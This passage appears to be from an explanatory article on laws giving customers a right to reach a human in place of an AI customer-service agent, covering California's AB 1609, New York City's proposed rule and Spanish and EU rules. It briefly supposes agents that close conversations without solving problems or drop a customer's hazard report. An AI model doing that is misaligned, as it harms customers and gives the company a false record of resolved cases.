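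Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, so customers can't sue under it. According to the National Law Review, they may still try to use a violation as the basis for a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. The penalty under AB 1609 is up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The text is unclear on whether a broken transfer button that stops 1,000 customers counts as one violation or 1,000, so the maximum penalty could be $5,000 or almost $10 million.

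The law exempts hospitals' communications about health care, consumer reporting agencies such as credit bureaus, lines meant only for other businesses, and telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules. It also excuses a business that can't comply because of an emergency, an IT outage or other unforeseen circumstances beyond its control. A company with no telephone service doesn't have to start one if customers can promptly reach a person some other way.

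### From five minutes to fifteen

The bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, first proposed a much stricter rule. The version his office (2026) announced in January would have given customers a live representative within five minutes, by phone or online chat. By 14 April, legislators had changed this to a good-faith effort to provide one within 15 minutes, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) collects the official summaries of each version, which show the other changes.

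| | Early version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | One hour |
| Standard | The company must connect the customer | The company must make a good-faith effort |
| Phone service | Some companies must offer it | Nobody has to start offering it |
| Complaints about not reaching a person | The company must have a process | No such duty |
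| Attorney General | May write detailed regulations | No such power |
| Who can be penalised | Companies with a pattern or practice of violations | Any covered company that commits a violation |

The last change made the law stricter, since prosecutors no longer need to prove a pattern. In a version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, customers on some platforms could choose to deal with the person by text, email or phone, but under the final law the company decides.

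The time limit strongly affects staffing. With four employees in the queue example, about 4% of customers wait more than 15 minutes, but 15% wait more than five. Reducing the share who wait more than five minutes to 4% takes five employees. Companies covered by AB 1609 usually have much larger teams, which need proportionally fewer extra people because busy and quiet moments even out.

### New York City's proposal

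On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that is stricter than California's in several ways. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rule would cover any company doing business in the city and any system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating, including old-fashioned phone menus as well as AI agents. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* reports that the city's announcement sets no minimum company size, so the rule would probably apply to a small shop with a chatbot.

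Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the rule would not apply to airlines and national banks, which are under federal jurisdiction. The National Law Review treats it as an open question whether the rule would apply to banks.

Companies would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system, even if nobody is likely to be fooled. They would also have to offer a transfer to a person in a single step, such as a button, a voice command or a menu choice. According to Infobae, customers wouldn't have to justify the request or go through further automated stages. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company would have to tell customers how else to reach a person, for example by giving its opening hours, an email address, or a way to leave a message with a stated reply time.

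Some current designs would probably break this rule because reaching a person takes more than one step. Salesforce's voice agent, for example, can require callers to give an email address before it transfers them. Other designs transfer customers only after they ask for a person a second time. An agent could still ask what the problem is while the customer waits in the queue.

A company that offered none of these routes to a person would face a rebuttable presumption that it had engaged in a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice, so it would have to disprove the deception without the city first proving it.

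According to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), the proposal would also ban advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" directing customers to menus that don't address their questions, or giving them "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information". It is hard to tell from the quoted words whether one wrong answer would violate the ban. Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked Bloomberg Law how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem.

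Companies also couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the technology. Three city agencies already took that position in a joint enforcement statement on 1 October, and the rule would make it part of the city's regulations. Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for its chatbot would therefore fail in New York too.

The rule would require companies to keep records for three years. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) lists logs of every covered interaction, the disclosures made at the start, annual totals, and proof of the alternatives offered to customers who couldn't be transferred. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, companies would also have to count the conversations resolved without a transfer and those with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Comparing the two counts could reveal an agent that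 closes conversations without solving the problem. But the logs would record only whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative, not whether the person fixed anything.

Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for a third or later violation within two years of an earlier penalty. Companies might also have to compensate customers. These sums are small for a large company, but the mayor has separately proposed the POWER Act, which would let customers and some non-profits sue. The National Law Review expects that violations of the final rule could support such claims, with statutory penalties of up to $2,500 each.

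The rule is not yet in force. The city first scheduled both the public hearing and the comment deadline for 19 November, and some law-firm summaries still give that date. On 28 October, Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026) carried a city announcement giving 18 December as the comment deadline, and Legal 500 lists the hearing for the same day. WilmerHale still described the rule as a proposal on 26 November. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, has said the start date depends on how many comments arrive and that companies will then get time to adapt.

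The city justified the rule with figures showing that chatbots resolve 17% of billing disputes and 58% of returns or cancellations. These come from a Gartner survey published in 2023, before most companies had agents built on language models, so they are poor evidence of how often today's agents fail.

### Delivery apps, a federal bill and European rules

California already had a narrower rule for food delivery. AB 578, in force since January 2026, requires delivery platforms to let customers reach a person when the automated system can't deal with their problem. It applies even to platforms too small to be covered by AB 1609.

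US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. It would make companies disclose when they use AI in customer service and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. It is also meant to protect US jobs, so companies that moved call centres abroad could lose access to federal grants and loans. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

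Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025, took effect at the end of December 2025 and gave companies 12 months to adapt, so most have a few weeks left. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. These companies can't rely on automated systems alone, and a customer who asks for a person must get one. The target is to answer 95% of such calls in under three minutes on average, which is stricter than the five-minute limit that California abandoned.

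The EU's Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, such as insurance bought online. Member states have had to apply it since 19 June 2026. If the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot, the consumer has a right to human intervention on request before signing the contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. Someone disputing a claim two years after buying a policy may therefore first have to argue that the case is justified.

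The EU's AI Act only requires disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Maine and Utah also have disclosure laws. None of these disclosure rules gives a customer the right to speak to a person.

### Arguments over a right to a person

Opponents of AB 1609, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to fixed response times for customer service. Staff who must pick up the next call within minutes may hurry the customer they are already helping. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, accepted that reaching a person can be difficult, but its March testimony, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), called the response times too rigid and argued that gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's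 goals.

The worry about rushing is reasonable, since the easiest way to shorten a queue without hiring anyone is to end calls sooner. The final version of AB 1609 partly addresses this by allowing appointments, but it still measures only waiting time. A company that cut its average call from 12 minutes to eight would look better under the law even if more customers had to call again.

Another objection is that compliance with New York's rule may raise prices, as Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, warns. If a company with two million conversations a month had to transfer an extra 1% of them, at the $5 per escalation used earlier, it would spend another $100,000 a month, or five cents per conversation, which a large company can afford. Small firms may find the record-keeping harder than the transfers. New York would let them give an email address when nobody is on duty,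 but they would have to keep a log of every chat for three years, and many would depend on their software supplier to do it.

Levitin also doubts that customers will get much help from a person who is bound by a script or lacks authority. The Air Canada case supports him, because Jake Moffatt reached an employee and still got no refund. AB 1609 doesn't require that the person be able to grant a refund or correct a bill. But Levitin's doubt is a better reason to add that requirement than to leave customers with the chatbot, since even an employee without authority can usually find someone who has it.

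Supporters emphasise the harm to customers who can't reach anybody. Assemblymember Zbur's office argued in May that delays can affect access to medicines, health care, travel and utility accounts. Some of those delays will continue because the final law exempts hospitals. Levine says companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" and that he worries AI will make this worse.

Levine's accusation also helps explain why competition might not solve the problem. Companies can gain when customers give up on refunds, and shoppers can't easily see before they buy how hard it is to reach a person. A company that made it easy would bear the cost and get little credit. This is a good argument for requiring a way to reach a person, but it doesn't show whether the time limit should be three minutes, 15 minutes or the next working day.

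### Must a company escalate without being asked?

AB 1609 doesn't require an AI agent to hand a safety report to a person if the customer doesn't ask for one. The 15-minute limit applies to a customer who types "agent" because she can't reset her password, but not to one who calmly reports a loose cot rail without asking for a person. A company that planned its staffing only around the legal limit might answer the password question first. The law doesn't force it to, because it can offer that customer an appointment and deal with the cot rail immediately.

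AB 578 comes closer to an escalation rule, because its duty applies when the automated system fails. But the customer will often have to point out the failure. New York's proposal would give companies a reason to escalate without being asked when an agent keeps giving useless answers, but a company could also comply by improving the answers.

Under Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, a company generally may not leave a decision with legal or similarly significant effects entirely to software. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the customer has explicitly consented to, but in those two cases the customer can demand that a person intervene. Refusing a loan can fall under this article, but refusing to waive a £15 late fee probably doesn't.

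None of these laws requires a person to approve the agent's drafts either. AB 1609 doesn't clearly require the person who takes over to write the replies. An employee who approves the agent's drafts is still a person providing customer service, so a company could arguably comply by connecting the customer to someone who mostly approves drafts.

The AI Act gives companies a small incentive to have a person review AI-generated text. A company that publishes such text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This rule might apply to a notice about a dangerous product, but it wouldn't apply to a reply about a late parcel.

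The clearest legal reasons for an agent to hand over a case when the customer hasn't asked for a person come from rules on particular subjects, such as medicines, unsafe products and financial complaints. For example, a kettle maker could put every customer who asks for a person through to one within 15 minutes and still miss the 24-hour deadline for reporting a hazard, if its agent closed a chat with a burned customer without passing on her report.
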